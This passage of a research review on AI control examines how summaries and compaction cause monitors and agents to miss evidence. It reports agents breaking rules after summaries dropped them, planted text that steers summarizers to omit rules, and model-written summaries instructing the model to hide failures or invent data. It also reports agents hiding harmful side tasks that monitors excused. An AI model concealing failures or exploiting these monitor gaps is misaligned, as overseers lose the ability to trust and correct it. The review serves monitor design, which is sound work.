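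These figures measure a reviewer's effort, so we can't compare them directly with the detection rates of other monitors. The researchers used fixed rules to identify the cheating, which a reviewer might not recognize as quickly. Hodoscope works less well when every group misbehaves equally often, and a harmful act that occurs only once may not stand out on the map.

Giving a monitor examples of cheating doesn't always improve its detection. The researchers added six examples, found with Hodoscope, to the instructions of four monitors that read full records. GPT-4o-mini's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68, but the share of cheating that GPT-5.4-mini caught at a 5 percent false-alarm rate fell from 86 to 58 percent. The examples may have caused GPT-5.4-mini to focus less on other kinds of cheating.

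### How often summaries omit or invent

Better measurements of what summaries leave out come from the summaries that agents use as their own memory. When an agent's record grows too long, many systems replace most of it with a summary that the agent then works from. This step is called compaction. These summaries serve a different purpose from those written for monitors, but they condense the same kind of record.

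Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a standing rule, such as never to send email outside the company. After a long stretch of other work, a model summarized the history, and the user then asked for something that would break the rule. With summaries of up to 300 words, the rule survived 88 percent of the time, close to the 0.9 in the earlier calculation. With only 15 words, it survived 23 percent of the time.

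The omissions changed what the agents did. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in view, but after one tight summary they broke it 30 percent of the time. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. In one comparison, GLM broke the rules 7 percent of the time after reading its own summaries and 53 percent of the time after reading DeepSeek's. A monitor that no longer has the rule would have similar trouble, because sending an email outside the company looks harmless to someone who doesn't know the company forbids it.

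*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined failures that compaction had caused in coding and web research. Roughly 90 percent came from omission alone, and the rest involved invention, with or without omission. In one case, an agent had three candidate answers and had partly confirmed the right one. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to the right one. The 90 percent is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often summaries leave something out.

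Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured how often summaries make false statements about what an agent may do. Two small open models summarized their own work, a program flagged suspicious summaries, and AI readers checked those against a list of permissions. The readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2 percent of one model's summaries and 2.4 percent of the other's, and invented permissions in 0.1 and 1.3 percent, respectively. These are probably underestimates, because the AI readers saw only the flagged summaries, and a person who checked a sample found more false statements than they had.

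Invented permissions are the more dangerous kind for a monitor because they make a violation look authorized. In one of Chu's examples, a colleague had approved a change and later withdrawn the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. Agents also acted on false permissions. In two sets of repeated runs, replacing them with neutral text reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 out of 120.

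An agent's summary of its own work is also a poor source for a monitor if the agent may be misaligned. According to Chu, OpenAI flagged 2.15 percent of the compaction summaries that one model wrote during training, and 0.27 percent of another's, because they contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without saying so.

### Text that influences its summarizer

A summarizer reads everything in the record, including text from outsiders and from the agent under suspicion. The attack on Clio showed that planted conversations can make a system of summaries reveal private information. Chen tested whether planted text can make a summarizer leave something out. The attacker controlled only material that the agent read while working, and tried to make the summary omit the agent's rule.

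A fixed version of the attack had little effect overall. Agents broke the rules in 28 percent of cases with it and 30 percent without it, though GLM's rate rose from 0 to 22 percent. A version that Chen optimized worked on every model. One model's rate rose from 0 percent with the fixed version to 65 percent with the optimized one. As with paraphrasers, testing with fixed attacks made the summarizer look much safer than it was.

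Chen's summarizers were meant to help an agent continue its task. A summarizer told to look for misconduct might be harder to influence. Zhong and colleagues tell theirs to ignore any instructions in the text, but they don't report testing this against an attacker. In Google's tests on Gemini, a similar warning made prompt injections succeed less often but didn't stop them all.

Text can influence a summarizer without giving it an instruction. A summarizer may correctly ignore a command to omit something and still report an upload as a backup because a comment calls it one. One precaution is to make the summarizer attribute such claims. "The agent uploaded the records and described this as a backup" gives the monitor a claim to check, while "the agent backed up the records" presents the claim as fact.

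### Quotations, originals and second opinions

Quoting key passages is a simple way to reduce distortion. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), summaries that select sentences from the source are less likely to contain invented details than those that reword it. Quoting also preserves exact sums, file names and expressions of doubt, which rewording often changes or drops.

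Ben-Levi and colleagues tested a monitor that works this way. One model reads the whole record and selects suspicious steps, and a second reads the exact commands and outputs of those steps and gives a score. They used 1,037 records in which a much stronger agent had hidden a harmful task, with all the agent's reasoning removed. They then had Claude Opus 5 classify 1,200 attacks that the six versions of this monitor had missed:

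| What went wrong | Missed attacks |
|---|---|
| The monitor didn't notice the attack | 621 |
| It described the harm but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 |
| It identified the attack but gave it too low a score | 272 |
| It noticed only part of the attack | 34 |

Even with exact quotations, omission was still the main cause of failure, and the monitor explained away the agent's behavior in nearly a quarter of the misses.

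To reduce these errors, Ben-Levi and colleagues attached notes, mostly produced by ordinary software, to each step. The notes recorded which steps had used the same files, which matched known security risks and which went beyond the user's request. With the notes, the monitor caught about a quarter of the attacks it had missed, including 23 percent of those it had excused. The best of the six monitors still caught only 52 percent of attacks at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

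In the version with notes, the model that judged the steps affected the results more than the model that selected them. In a smaller test, using GPT-4.1-mini for both jobs caught 18 percent of attacks. Using the stronger Qwen3.6-Flash only to select the steps raised this to 31 percent, using it only to judge them raised it to 46 percent, and using it for both raised it to 51 percent. A developer with a limited budget could therefore use a cheap model to select the steps to quote and a better one to judge them.

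Information that the monitor must have can also bypass the summarizer. Chen stored the agent's rule separately and added it back after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero in the main tests, with and without the attack. A monitor could receive the user's request and the company's rules in the same way. This doesn't work for evidence that nobody has yet recognized as important.

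Giving the monitor the original record solves that problem when the record is short enough. Huang and colleagues built a monitor that judges the full record as a whole and then examines a few critical passages closely. For each passage, it estimates how likely the evidence would be if the agent were misaligned and if it were innocent:

odds of misalignment = odds from the whole record × the ratio of the two estimates for each passage

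Suppose the odds that the agent is misaligned, judged from the whole record, are 2 to 3. If each of two passages is three times as likely to appear when the agent is misaligned, the odds become 2/3 × 3 × 3, or 6 to 1, a probability of about 86 percent. This calculation treats the passages as independent evidence, so it overstates the probability of misalignment when both reflect the same harmless habit.

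Averaged over the tests, this monitor had an AUC of 0.91, caught 74 percent of disguised attempts at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and used fewer tokens than the hierarchical monitor. A version without the ratios had nearly as high an AUC, so most of the gain came from combining the whole record with close reading. The disguised runs were not chosen to fool this monitor either.

When the original is too long, a developer can still check the summary for omissions. Chen and colleagues point out in *Slipstream* that comparing the summary with the source isn't enough, because leaving out a fact doesn't create a contradiction. They let an agent continue from the full record for a few steps while another model wrote the summary, then checked that the summary contained what those steps had relied on. This improved the agent's accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. A monitor could similarly check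 a summary of the first half of a record against the second half, though the facts an agent relies on may not be the ones that incriminate it.

Several independent summaries offer another kind of protection. In the closest test, Ben-Levi and colleagues averaged five judgments of the same quotations instead of relying on one. This raised detection from 51 to 60 percent for Qwen3.6-Flash and from 43 to 49 percent for GPT-5.4-mini.

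The possible gain is larger for summaries. If one three-level chain preserves a decisive detail with probability 0.729, at least one of three independent chains preserves it with probability 0.98. But suppose the summarizer always omits a fifth of such details because it treats them as unimportant, and the losses among the rest are random. One chain could still preserve 72.9 percent, but three together would preserve only about 80 percent. Summaries from different models, written under different instructions, are less likely to all omit the same kinds of details. The monitor can also use disagreements between them to choose which part of the original to read.
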